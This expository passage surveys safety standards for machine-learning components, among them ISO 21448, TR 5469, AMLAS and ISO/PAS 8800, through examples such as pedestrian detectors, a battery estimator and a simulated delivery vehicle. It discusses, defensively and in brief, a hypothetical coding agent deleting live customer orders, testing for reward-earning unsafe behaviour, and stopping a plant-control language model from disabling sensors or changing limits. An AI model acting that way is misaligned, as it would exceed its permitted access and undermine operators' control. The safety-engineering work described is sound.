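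Testers can also estimate exposure, meaning how often the car encounters each trigger. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how manufacturers can divide an overall criterion into targets for different classes of scenario. In the braking example, the manufacturer might allow low sun to cause a tenth of all unintended braking, or one case every 800,000 km. If the car drives into low sun once every 100 km, it can brake wrongly in at most one of every 8,000 encounters. To claim 95% confidence overall, the testers can estimate the frequency of low sun and the car's error rate with 97.5% confidence each. For the error rate, that takes almost 30,000 encounters without an error. Ordinary driving would supply that many in 3 million km, but the testers can also replay recorded sunsets through the software, with new recordings if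 the camera or its position changes. This approach saves a lot of driving, but it only works for triggers that somebody has already identified.

Statistical methods can estimate the risk from unknown hazards more directly. Good–Turing estimation, published in 1953, uses the number of things that appeared exactly once in a sample to estimate the total probability of everything the sample missed. In the example with 10,000 hazards, the fleet would meet about 905 of its 950 hazards only once. Dividing 905 by 10 million km gives an encounter with a previously unseen hazard every 11,000 km, which is the true remaining rate. The manufacturer would learn that the car was not ready, but not which hazards remained.

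The estimate is reliable only if the test routes resemble the roads that customers use and testers notice each hazard when it occurs. Testers also have to decide which events count as the same hazard. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the method to machine learning systems, identifies this decision as a key step. If testers treat every angle of the sun as a new hazard, almost everything they see will count as new. If they put all lighting problems into one category, they may conclude too early that little remains to be found.

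The critics are right that nobody can measure the size of the unknown hazardous area, because the number of scenarios depends on how finely one divides them. The total probability of those scenarios matters more for safety and can be estimated under the right conditions, but manufacturers have no agreed procedure to follow. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including scenario tests and Bayesian statistics. They found none that was both broadly accepted and fully worked out, and none that could replace driving on real roads.

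*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) suggests releasing cars with less statistical confidence in exchange for stricter monitoring afterwards. The approach also relies on careful engineering, a feasible amount of testing and a strong safety culture. It is more honest than pretending to have 95% confidence, but other road users bear the risk while the manufacturer learns.

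### Open environments

Burton and McDermid trace the difficulty to complexity. Streets are unpredictable, the car interacts with people and other machines, and it now makes decisions that a human who understood the context used to make. Engineers therefore cannot write down everything they want the car to do. Burton and McDermid call the difference between the intended and the specified function the "semantic gap". ISO's vocabulary makes this gap hard to discuss because it defines the intended functionality as the specified functionality.

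This leaves uncertainty about what counts as safe behaviour, how the car will react to something new, and whether the safety argument is complete. Burton and McDermid expect less uncertainty in a system that reads traffic signs and warns about speed limits than in one that recognises pedestrians in a city. They suggest that regulators consider how much uncertainty a system's task involves before approving it.

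Since some triggering conditions will always be unknown, Burton and McDermid want cars to be resilient, meaning able to absorb unforeseen events. One of their proposals is to add a second system that monitors the first and restricts it when risk rises. But they point out that if engineers could specify when the second system should step in, they could have designed the first to handle those conditions. The monitor helps only if it relies on different information or a different model of the world. Radar, for example, can detect an obstacle despite glare.

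They would also give more people a continuing duty. Vehicle operators would join manufacturers in tracking signs of rising risk and would report some of them to the regulator. They describe a British proposal under which the regulator would work with the manufacturer if only one make of car had too many accidents. If all makes had the same problem, the regulator might conclude that the rules were at fault and revise them. This usefully adds to ISO's process because a manufacturer that sees only its own fleet cannot easily tell these cases apart.

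### What a software agent or chatbot could borrow

Of the three standards, ISO 21448 comes closest to allowing for an incomplete specification. Its process still starts from a stated function and domain of use, and is used to identify harm caused by a vehicle's behaviour. Burton and McDermid similarly limit their proposals to machine learning that performs specific tasks in a well-defined context.

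A software agent with one job can meet these conditions. Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain its online shop. The function is to fix reported bugs, the domain is the shop's code and a test database, and one hazard is that the agent deletes customers' orders. ISO counts only injury to people as harm, so the company would have to extend the definition. The rest of the vocabulary fits well:

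- The agent may have a performance insufficiency if it cannot reliably tell the test database from the live one.
- Two databases with similar names could be the triggering condition.
- An employee who gives the agent an administrator's password commits direct misuse.
- A reviewer who approves the agent's changes without reading them commits indirect misuse.

The company can respond by modifying the system, for example by removing the agent's access to the live database, and then repeat its tests. It can also run trial sessions to look for unknown failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a stopping rule for such trials, based on the idea behind Good–Turing estimation. After each session, the rule gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will produce a new kind of failure. The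 company can check this limit as often as it likes and stop when the limit is low enough, without invalidating the statistical guarantee.

Li and colleagues tested the method by drawing at random from almost 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents. Bringing the limit below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. With an automatic labeller and careful checks on a sample, they needed only 896 careful checks but 8,943 sessions. Ten per cent is a loose limit, since a company that ran 1,000 sessions a day could still see failures of a kind absent from testing in up to 100 of them. The limit also ignores severity, so a clumsy edit counts the same as a deleted database.

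A general-purpose chatbot lacks more of what the standard needs. Its developer can still collect triggering conditions, such as long conversations that lead to worse medical advice, and can correct the model, retest it and monitor its use. But without a stated function, the developer has to decide case by case whether an answer reveals an insufficiency. A stated domain would help little, because users can ask about anything and the chatbot would itself have to detect when a question was outside that domain. Koopman and Widen describe the same problem in driverless cars, which have no driver to keep them within their domain.

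Vehicle-level harm has no obvious equivalent either. The concept is narrow even for cars, since a robotaxi that stops safely can still block a fire engine. A chatbot's words cause harm only through what people do with them, often out of the developer's sight, so the developer has nothing like the police statistics on rear-end collisions from which ISO derives a tolerable rate. A user may catch a wrong answer as a driver corrects the steering, but people often ask a chatbot because they do not know the answer.

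ISO 21448 also excludes deliberate abuse, which is among the main risks of a general-purpose model. Li and colleagues' method would not cover abuse either, because it requires test sessions drawn from the expected mix of uses, or from a mix that differs from it in a known way, and nobody knows in advance what people trying to break the model will ask.

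## Learned components and the missing specification

Under ISO 21448, manufacturers look for gaps in a specification and fill them. But nobody writes down how a learned pedestrian detector should recognise a person, so engineers need either a substitute for the written requirement or a different kind of check.

### From a hazard to a line of code

In ABB's example, a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. An engineer might turn this into a software requirement that the program read the pressure every 100 milliseconds and command the valve to open after two successive readings of 2.6 bar or more. A programmer then implements this with a comparison and a counter. A tester feeds the program readings of 2.59, 2.60 and 2.61 bar, then a single false spike, and checks when the command appears. Later tests cover the program on its own hardware, then the whole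 function with a real valve and a stopwatch.

Engineers draw this sequence as a V. The left side runs down from the hazard to the code, and the right side runs back up through the tests, each of which checks a document from the same level on the left. Forward traceability means every requirement leads to some code and a test. Backward traceability means every piece of code leads back to a requirement, and every requirement to a hazard. If the valve opens at 2.8 bar, engineers can follow the chain to find out whether the analyst, the designer or the programmer introduced the wrong number.

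### Training data and a loss function

Developers of a pedestrian detector start with images in which people have marked the pedestrians. The detector is a neural network with millions of adjustable weights. A loss function combines all its errors on the training images into one number, and a training program adjusts the weights to make that number smaller. A simple version is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

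Here xᵢ is one of N training examples, yᵢ is its label, and f(xᵢ; θ) is the detector's output with weights θ. The function ℓ penalizes the difference between output and label, and wᵢ sets how much that example counts.

The formula and the images contain no explicit requirement that the detector find people in wheelchairs. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 pedestrians in the training images use wheelchairs, and all examples count equally. A detector that misses only those 100 still finds 99.9% of pedestrians, so training does little to correct it. If the developers make each wheelchair user count 50 times as much, the group's share of the total rises from 0.1% to nearly 5%. This choice affects who the car hits, although developers may see it as routine tuning.

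### Why verification becomes harder

In 2024 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report lists five problems with verifying and validating learned components.

The most basic problem with learned components is that no specification exists before training. Engineers choose training data and a loss function instead, so they can't trace each aspect of the component's behaviour to a specific statement.

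Engineers also cannot isolate one behaviour of a learned component from the others. In conventional software, each risk has its own countermeasure, which a tester can check separately. But adding images of wheelchair users to a detector's training set may also change how the detector reacts to cyclists or shopping trolleys, so developers have to test everything again after correcting one fault.

Test coverage is limited for a related reason. Testers of conventional software base some tests on the problem and others on the structure of the code. The structure of the code roughly matches that of the problem, which keeps the number of tests manageable. For example, a test of the 2.6 bar limit exercises one comparison in the program. But a neural network has no part that corresponds to wheelchairs in the same way.

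The outputs of a trained network are also hard to predict. The network usually gives the same answer to the same image, but a slightly different image can produce a different answer, and an engineer cannot tell which differences will matter by reading the weights. Finally, conditions change after release and no longer match the training data, so even a thorough analysis goes out of date.

TR 5469 illustrates the missing specification with a safety goal of detecting all pedestrians on the road. Engineers would have to define every possible kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. The report contrasts this with standards for person-detecting sensors, which define detection through measurements, such as how many pixels must return a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can trace such a requirement whatever technology they use. But these standards mainly serve industrial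 machines, which can stop for any object of roughly the right size. A car that braked for every such object would be dangerous, so its detector has to distinguish people from other objects.

### An early analysis of ISO 26262

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) identified five areas where machine learning would cause problems under the first edition of the car standard: the definition of a hazard, the types of fault, the use of training sets, the extent of machine learning within a system, and the required software techniques.

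Part 6 of the standard listed 75 software techniques, of which 34 applied to individual software units. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of these made no sense for a learned component, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, since a network has no variable names. The other 60% or so were usable, directly or after adaptation. Engineers can test boundary values without looking inside a component, and can inject faults into a network by breaking connections. But many of the highly recommended techniques that carried over directly were for the lower ASILs.

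Salay and colleagues proposed allowing machine learning for functions that engineers cannot specify fully. They cited psychological research suggesting that rules only partly define human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. Programmers may therefore be unable to write a good pedestrian detector by hand. For such functions, the standard should require a partial specification instead of a complete one, along with specifications for the training set and measures of its coverage. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than 9 feet tall could filter out some false detections. The standard could still require conventional programming for functions that engineers can specify fully. At high ASILs, where better data alone would probably not reduce errors enough, it should also require protection against the remaining errors, such as a second detector with different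 training data.

Standards bodies have since taken up much of this. ISO 21448 has widened the range of hazards that manufacturers must consider. TR 5469 reviews the software techniques in IEC 61508 and finds that most of them apply to the supporting code, but that rules on coding and program structure are very difficult to apply to the trained model. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, includes a similar gap analysis of ISO 26262.

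The proposed division by type of function has been less widely adopted. ISO/PAS 8800 applies wherever engineers allocate safety requirements to AI, whether or not they could have specified the function and programmed it conventionally. Salay and colleagues also advised against end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because it removes the separate components that engineers specify and check, but the industry has pursued it anyway. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) uses an end-to-end driver assistance system as its main example and describes end-to-end driving as an achievable engineering target.

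### Data requirements for each hazard

Since engineers cannot write down the behaviour they want, they can try to write down the data that should produce and test it. TR 5469 links these data requirements to the hazard analysis through four questions. For a car that might hit a person in a wheelchair, they become:

- Do the datasets include this scenario at all?
- Do the test images cover all reasonable variations, such as darkness, rain, and a wheelchair partly hidden by a parked car?
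- Are there enough images of each situation, and are they diverse enough?
- Does the detector give stable answers when an image changes in ways that would not matter to a person?

The second question can involve many combinations of conditions. Suppose the team describes each image by four kinds of lighting, four kinds of weather, five ways of moving, four distances and three degrees of concealment, which makes 4 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 960 combinations. For moderately demanding applications, TR 5469 suggests covering every pair of important values instead. A few dozen images could cover all the pairs, but one picture of a wheelchair at night is almost no evidence of how often the detector fails in those conditions. By the rule of three, a claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000 would again require about 3,000 independent images without a miss. For the most demanding applications, TR 5469 suggests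 stricter combinations, chosen according to the severity of each risk.

ISO and IEC are also developing the ISO/IEC 5259 series, a set of general standards for data quality. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) listed the overview and management requirements as published and the parts on quality measures and governance as still in development. The series can help a company manage its data consistently, but the company can learn only from the hazard analysis that it needs to look for wheelchairs.

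A correct dataset also does not guarantee a correct detector. TR 5469 acknowledges that training on well-designed data may still fail to produce the intended behaviour, so the data requirements need to be part of a larger argument.

### AMLAS: building the argument in stages

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), gives a method for constructing that argument. The method produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. AMLAS has six stages and 17 activities. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before release and then stays fixed.

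*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

| Stage | Input | Output in the original method | Change for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements, and descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component | None |
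| 2. Safety requirements | The component's safety requirements | Requirements in terms that developers can implement and test | Requirements cover sequences of actions and overlap with those for the whole system |
| 3. Data management | The testable requirements | Data requirements, their justification, and datasets for development, testing and verification | Plans for training, testing and verification replace the datasets |
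| 4. Model learning | Requirements, development data and internal test data | The model, a development log and internal test results | The log includes the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Requirements, verification data and the model | Verification results and a log | Tests look for behaviour that earns reward but is unsafe |
| 6. Deployment | The model, system requirements and realistic scenarios | Integration test results and a log of erroneous outputs | The log covers sequences of events |

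At the end of each stage, the team adds its evidence and reasoning to the safety case. If a test fails, the team goes back to whichever earlier stage needs changing. The process takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking component, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) reports that few tools exist to automate this work.

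The second stage does most to replace the missing specification. Hawkins and colleagues start from a requirement that, at 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. Their detector draws a rectangle around each pedestrian, so they require the rectangle to be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole pedestrian.

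A tester can check this requirement by measurement, as with a pressure limit. But it is precise only about the pedestrian's position. Someone marking the images still has to decide who counts as a pedestrian and whether the rectangle around a wheelchair user should include the wheelchair.

### A reward function as a specification

Imrie and colleagues tested their version on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60% of missions, spend at most 20 timesteps per mission in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The developers rewarded it for approaching the goal and deducted 0.1 for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

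These numbers reflect a decision that appears nowhere in the safety requirements. One collision carries the same penalty as 100 timesteps in an unsafe zone, not counting the reward the vehicle loses when a collision ends its mission. A safety engineer might reject that ratio, but would first have to know that the developers had chosen one. Recording the reward function in the development log at least lets someone ask about it.

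In 1,000 random trials, the vehicle reached its goal 60.2% of the time, spent an average of 15.94 timesteps in unsafe zones and collided in 7.56% of missions. The developers concluded that it met the requirements. A separate verification team, whose plan the developers had not seen, then ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle. The success rate was 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones 23.48 timesteps. The team recommended going back to the data management stage.

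This is a good argument for independent verification, but it also shows how loosely a test can match a requirement. Missions averaged 15.94 timesteps, but some may still have taken 20 or more. The initial 60.2% is also compatible with a true success rate of about 57%, and the later fall to 57.6% could easily be chance. The longer time in unsafe zones is harder to dismiss because it was about 50% above the average in the verification team's ordinary trials.

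Written requirements can contain mistakes too. The paper defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as reaching the goal, but its formula for success requires state 2 in at least 60% of missions. The reported results match the intended meaning, so this is presumably a slip in the text. A reader can find it by comparing two lines, which is an advantage of writing a requirement down, because nobody can proofread a trained network this way.

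### The lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 brings these ideas into the car industry's own lifecycle. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can produce faster than a full standard. In their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) count 49 binding requirements in the specification. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

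*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which conventional software cleans up a sensor signal before passing it to a neural network. ISO 26262 covers the software, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network. The table summarises the main steps.

| Step | Input | Output | Evidence for the safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Requirements that vehicle engineers allocate to the AI system, and a description of its expected inputs | Refined requirements with measures and thresholds | A link from each refined requirement to an allocated one |
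| Design | The refined requirements | A type of AI, an architecture and protective measures | Reasons for these choices |
| Data | The refined requirements | Dataset requirements and datasets | Safety analysis, verification and validation of the datasets |
| Testing | The trained component, then the complete AI system | Test results at both levels | Measured performance compared with the thresholds |
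| Safety analysis | The design and test results | Causes of errors, and changes to data, design or requirements | Reasons to believe that the remaining risk is low enough |
| Evaluation | The results of all earlier steps | A decision on whether the safety argument holds | The complete argument |
| Operation | The released system and its argument | Field data, and new approval for any modified version | Periodic re-evaluation of the argument |

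Each AI safety requirement must link to its dataset requirements, and each dataset requirement must link back. If the detector misses wheelchair users, engineers can look up which dataset requirement covers them and check whether the images met it. These links restore part of the chain from hazard to test, but a gap remains at training, where nobody can say which images produced which behaviour.

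The process also allows for an AI system that never meets its requirements. In that case, the engineers redesign the vehicle function. They might restrict the conditions in which it operates or add a different kind of sensor to make the network's task easier.

ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for the document to set detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptable, so each project has to make its own safety argument. This is sensible for a young technology, but it gives assessors fewer specific requirements to check a company against. An argument that a company invents for a single project also lacks the long track record of the methods in IEC 61508.

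Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, because vehicle engineers do it under the other standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 therefore assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into testable performance targets for the AI component. There is no settled way to do this for cars that drive themselves while a person stands ready to take over. AMLAS similarly assumes that the component's safety requirements are correct. Both methods help engineers refine requirements that someone else has supplied.

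Companies have only begun to use ISO/PAS 8800. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed twelve industry professionals and researchers, used the answers to develop tools, and then asked six people to evaluate the tools. Some interviewees knew the document well, but their organisations mostly had no formal way of following it. The sample is small, and no law requires companies to follow the document.

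### Doing at least as well as a person

Engineers can compare a detector with people's ability to recognise pedestrians instead of defining a pedestrian. AMLAS allows teams to base the acceptable risk on an existing system or on expert opinion. For software that screens X-rays for cancer, Hawkins and colleagues suggest setting the rates of correct and false alarms by taking into account what human experts achieve and how closely doctors check the results. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* describes criteria that require an automated driving function to create no more risk than a competent human driver.

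To apply this to the detector, a team could show drivers and the detector the same recordings and count how many pedestrians each misses. This gives a clear result without a definition of a pedestrian's shape. The team still needs a correct answer for each recording, so it has to either decide who counts as a pedestrian or film scenes in which it already knows where everyone is.

As in Koopman and Widen's example of pedestrian deaths, an overall comparison can also hide a serious failure. Suppose that drivers miss 5 in every 1,000 pedestrians, whether or not they use wheelchairs. The detector misses 4 in 1,000 people on foot but 100 in 1,000 wheelchair users, who make up 0.5% of pedestrians. Overall it misses

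0.995 × 4 + 0.005 × 100 ≈ 4.5 in 1,000,

so it beats the drivers while being 20 times worse for wheelchair users. The team can prevent this by comparing each group separately, but it first has to think of the groups. Human performance is useful for setting a threshold, but it does not replace the hazard analysis.

### Two case studies

Skoglund and colleagues applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a neural network that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. A simple conventional monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate.

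A learned component can be opaque and still have a clear specification. For example, when a neural network estimates a battery's charge, engineers can require the estimate to be within a few percentage points of the true value and check it against a laboratory measurement. Pedestrian detection is harder to specify because people have to judge what the correct answer is.

Skoglund and colleagues tested how the network reacts to faulty sensors by fixing one bit of a voltage, current or temperature reading at 0 or 1. They did this for 62 bits of each reading, 372 cases in total. Voltage faults caused the largest errors and temperature faults the smallest, even though faults fixed at 0 distorted the temperature readings most. One voltage fault had a significant effect only when the battery was below about 44% charge, so testers who used only a full battery would have missed it.

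The training data consisted of six discharge cycles, with no charging. Skoglund and colleagues believe their results are also illustrative for charging, and they aimed to demonstrate an assessment rather than approve a product. But overcharging happens while a battery is charging, so this dataset would fail the first of TR 5469's four questions. Skoglund and colleagues also left evaluating the monitor's effectiveness for later work.

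*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, examines a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The hazard is that the car mistakes a similar nearby road for the motorway and offers the function there. Severity, exposure and controllability are all rated 2, so the hazard gets no ASIL, but ISO 21448 still requires the engineers to assess the risk.

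From one requirement, to use several kinds of sensor to keep the function within its permitted area, the engineers derived nine detailed ones. They include:

- The component must distinguish permitted from other roads with at least 99% accuracy, and make no more than one false classification in ten hours.
- Its accuracy may fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is wrong by 5 metres or the weather is moderately bad.
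- Its accuracy may differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads.
- If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

The engineers present these numbers as a proof of concept. The numbers show that a vague goal can lead to statements a tester can check, but also that much work remains. The component calculates its confidence at least five times a second. If it also classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the second half of the same requirement allows one.

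Even the stricter limit is not enough by itself. At 100 km/h, it permits one false classification every 1,000 km. The paper's example target for the whole function is one undesired event per million kilometres, so meeting it requires that at most one in 1,000 false classifications leads to such an event. The engineers would need evidence for that ratio, and the paper proposes tightening the requirements if tests show too much risk.

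Another requirement is that the car must slow to 10 km/h or less if its estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds. This requirement is easy to test, but slowing that much on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision. A precise requirement can still be wrong, as in many of the incidents HSE analysed.

### What a data requirement specifies

Abbaspour and colleagues describe a shift towards treating data as a safety-critical product, just as software code is. A data requirement is much like a conventional specification. Someone writes it down, links it to a hazard and checks whether the dataset complies. For example, a dataset with 200 images of wheelchair users at night would fail a requirement for 3,000.

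A requirement on training data specifies the dataset rather than the detector. It is like specifying the grade of steel and the welding method for a pressure vessel. Both matter, but the plant owner also wants to know what pressure the finished vessel can withstand. Such requirements give a reason to expect good behaviour, but a weaker one when engineers have little experience with the process.

A labelled test set with a pass mark comes closer to a specification of behaviour. For example, the detector might have to find at least 2,997 of the 3,000 people marked in the images. This requirement defines what the detector should do only for those images. Applying the result to the road requires a statistical argument that the images represent what the car will meet. The people who build the dataset can therefore use a data requirement as a specification, but those deciding whether the car is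 safe can use it only as evidence.

### Who answers for a label

The person who wrote the 2.6 bar figure for the pressure vessel can explain why they chose it. The work of specifying the detector is spread among the engineers who describe the data, the drivers who collect it and the labellers who mark it. In the battery study, for example, one group recorded the data, another trained the network, and Skoglund and colleagues assessed it years later. The first two groups could not have considered the hazard analysis because it did not yet exist.

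Labellers make decisions that a specifier would otherwise make. In an example in TR 5469, two people label each image independently and a third relabels a random 10%. This catches careless mistakes but not mistakes in the instructions. If the instructions say to mark people who are walking, all three labellers will leave out wheelchair users, and their labels will agree. The labelling instructions are the closest thing the detector has to a definition of a pedestrian, so a safety engineer should review them as carefully as a pressure limit.

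It would be unfair to hold individual labellers answerable for what the detector does, because they may not know what hazard the images relate to and they have no authority over the release of the car. The person who approves the labelling instructions, the dataset and the pass mark is a better candidate. Unlike the person who set the 2.6 bar limit, the approver cannot say exactly what the component will do, but can explain why the data should be good enough. Labellers also need a way to report cases that the instructions do not cover, since they may be the first to see them.

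Automated labelling complicates this further. Abbaspour and colleagues describe systems in which models label most of the data, other software checks the labels, and people verify complex scenes. Human labellers could not keep up with the data that modern fleets collect. But if the labelling model misses wheelchair users, it passes the omission on to the detector, and the people checking complex scenes may never see those images. ISO/PAS 8800 has general requirements for confidence in development tools, but ISO states that it gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI. The professionals interviewed by Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld wanted to automate more of their work, yet insisted on keeping a person involved so that someone would be accountable. For that accountability to mean much here, the person would have to check a random sample of all the images, including those that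 the model labelled with high confidence.

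## Which AI the standards admit to safety functions, and how the rest is guarded

A learned component might not belong in a safety function even if its data is good and it has passed its test. Engineers can instead give it a less critical job and leave the protection to conventional equipment. ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, contains a scheme for making this choice. When it appeared in 2024, the mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade it.

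In the mailing-list post *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), the head of functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, writes that anyone who used AI for safety today would have to explain why they took the risk. But Kindermann adds that an engineer may one day have to explain an accident that AI would have prevented.

### Technology classes and usage levels

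TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II is technology that existing standards cover only partly, but for which engineers can identify further requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough.
- Class III is technology that existing standards do not cover and for which nobody knows suitable additional methods.

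A separate rating, the usage level, describes how close the AI comes to the safety function. The table combines the two.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| A2 | Part of the safety system without such decisions, for example in diagnostics | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
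| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
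| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because engineers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The class makes no difference at level D, because the safety function would work just as well even if the AI did something absurd. Level D is also the only level where the AI may keep learning during operation. At the other levels, training has to end before release, because each later change would move the system further from the version engineers validated.

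A company with a class III component can therefore look for evidence that would move the component into class II, or redesign the system so that the component is at level D. Research may also change a component's class even if the component stays the same, because the line between classes II and III depends on which methods people know. The report gives no numerical test for that line, and it presents the whole table as an example. The company that wants to sell the product will usually propose the classification, and it has an obvious interest in a favourable one. An independent assessor should probably review the classification as strictly as the hazard analysis, because a mistake in it also weakens all the later checks.

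### Four examples

Suppose a shutdown function needs the pressure at a point where no pressure sensor fits, so an engineer estimates it in bar from two temperatures in degrees Celsius:

p = 0.5 + 0.02 T₁ + 0.01 T₂.

A reviewer can compare each coefficient with the physics of the vessel. If each thermometer may be wrong by up to 2 degrees, the reviewer can also calculate that these errors shift the estimate by at most 0.02 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.06 bar. This hand-tuned linear model is class I, and engineers may use it at level A1 under existing standards. If a training program had chosen the coefficients, TR 5469 would allow the same class, because the class depends on what people can check and an engineer could still analyse and verify the coefficients afterwards.

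Nobody can calculate a comparable bound by reading the millions of weights in a pedestrian detector. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to be class II or III, while the software libraries that run them can be class I. The detector is at level A1 if its output makes the car brake automatically. It belongs in class II if the team can support it with requirements for data and testing. AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 are meant to help teams do this. If the team can't, the table offers no way to use the detector for automatic braking.

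A language model that drafts code for the shutdown function is at level B1, because the finished program will close the valve without human approval. The model looks like class III, since no agreed set of properties would show that it writes correct safety code. According to the table, no adequate methods are known for this combination. This seems too strict if engineers review every line, trace it to a requirement and test it. Their evidence would then concern the code, which is conventional software, and they would not need to understand the model, just as they do not need to understand a human programmer's brain.

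IEC's rules for development tools offer a way to make that argument. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 part 3 covers software used to develop a safety system, and the version that went to the final vote has a new annex of requirements for such tools. In its draft definitions, IEC distinguishes direct verification of a tool's output, which depends on no other software tool, from indirect verification, which does. An engineer who reads the drafted code verifies it directly. If the engineer relies on a program that checks a mathematical proof of the code, the verification is indirect, and the engineer needs grounds for trusting the checker. Engineers may not be able to read code as fast as the model drafts it. If the model drafts 5,000 lines in an hour and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, the review takes 25 hours, so reviewers will be under pressure to rely on tools or to skim.

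The last example is a language model that reads plant measurements and operators' notes and adjusts the pumps and valves. If it also decided when to shut the plant down, it would be a class III technology at level A1, which the table rules out. The owner could still replace the ordinary control system with the model, while keeping a separate conventional shutdown function. The model would then be at level C or D, depending on whether it can influence the shutdown. For level D, engineers would have to ensure that the model cannot change the pressure limit, disable a sensor or put the system into maintenance mode.

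### The third edition of IEC 61508

The drafts of the third edition adopt these classes under the name "software technology classes". The scope in IEC's 2025 draft of part 1 covers class I, and covers class II in combination with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in development. This scope statement does not mention class III, although the hardware that runs class III software can have a SIL.

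The scope of part 3, which contains the software requirements, is harder to interpret. In the draft, IEC wrote that the document applies to class I, then listed classes II and III after a semicolon without saying whether it applies to them. Parts 1 and 3 also cite different clauses of part 4 for the definitions, with part 1 citing 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 and part 3 citing 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In the draft of part 4, clause 3.2.17 defines direct verification. These are probably editing mistakes, but a supplier of a class II detector would want to know whether part 3 covers its product.

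National committees finished voting on the final drafts of parts 1 and 3 on 13 November 2026. IEC had not published the edition by the middle of that month. IEC's summary of the final draft of part 1 lists a clarification of the scope on AI among the significant changes but does not give the new wording. The same entry covers human factors and security, and limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and to references to external guidance. This suggests that the third edition will contain few technical requirements for AI and will leave most to documents such as TS 22440. The rule on class II could still differ from the one in the 2025 draft.

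### The status of TS 22440

ISO and IEC originally planned TS 22440 as a single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*. On 6 May 2024 they replaced it with three parts: part 1 contains the requirements, part 2 the guidance and part 3 the examples. National bodies had until 11 April 2026 to comment on the committee draft of part 3, an early version of the text. In October 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) still described the specification as a committee draft.

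All three parts cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the three parts. Kindermann describes part of this work as explaining functional safety management to the AI side, including how to manage requirements and versions and provide solid proof that a concept is valid. People who feed data into a system and are satisfied when it behaves well may not have thought about these.

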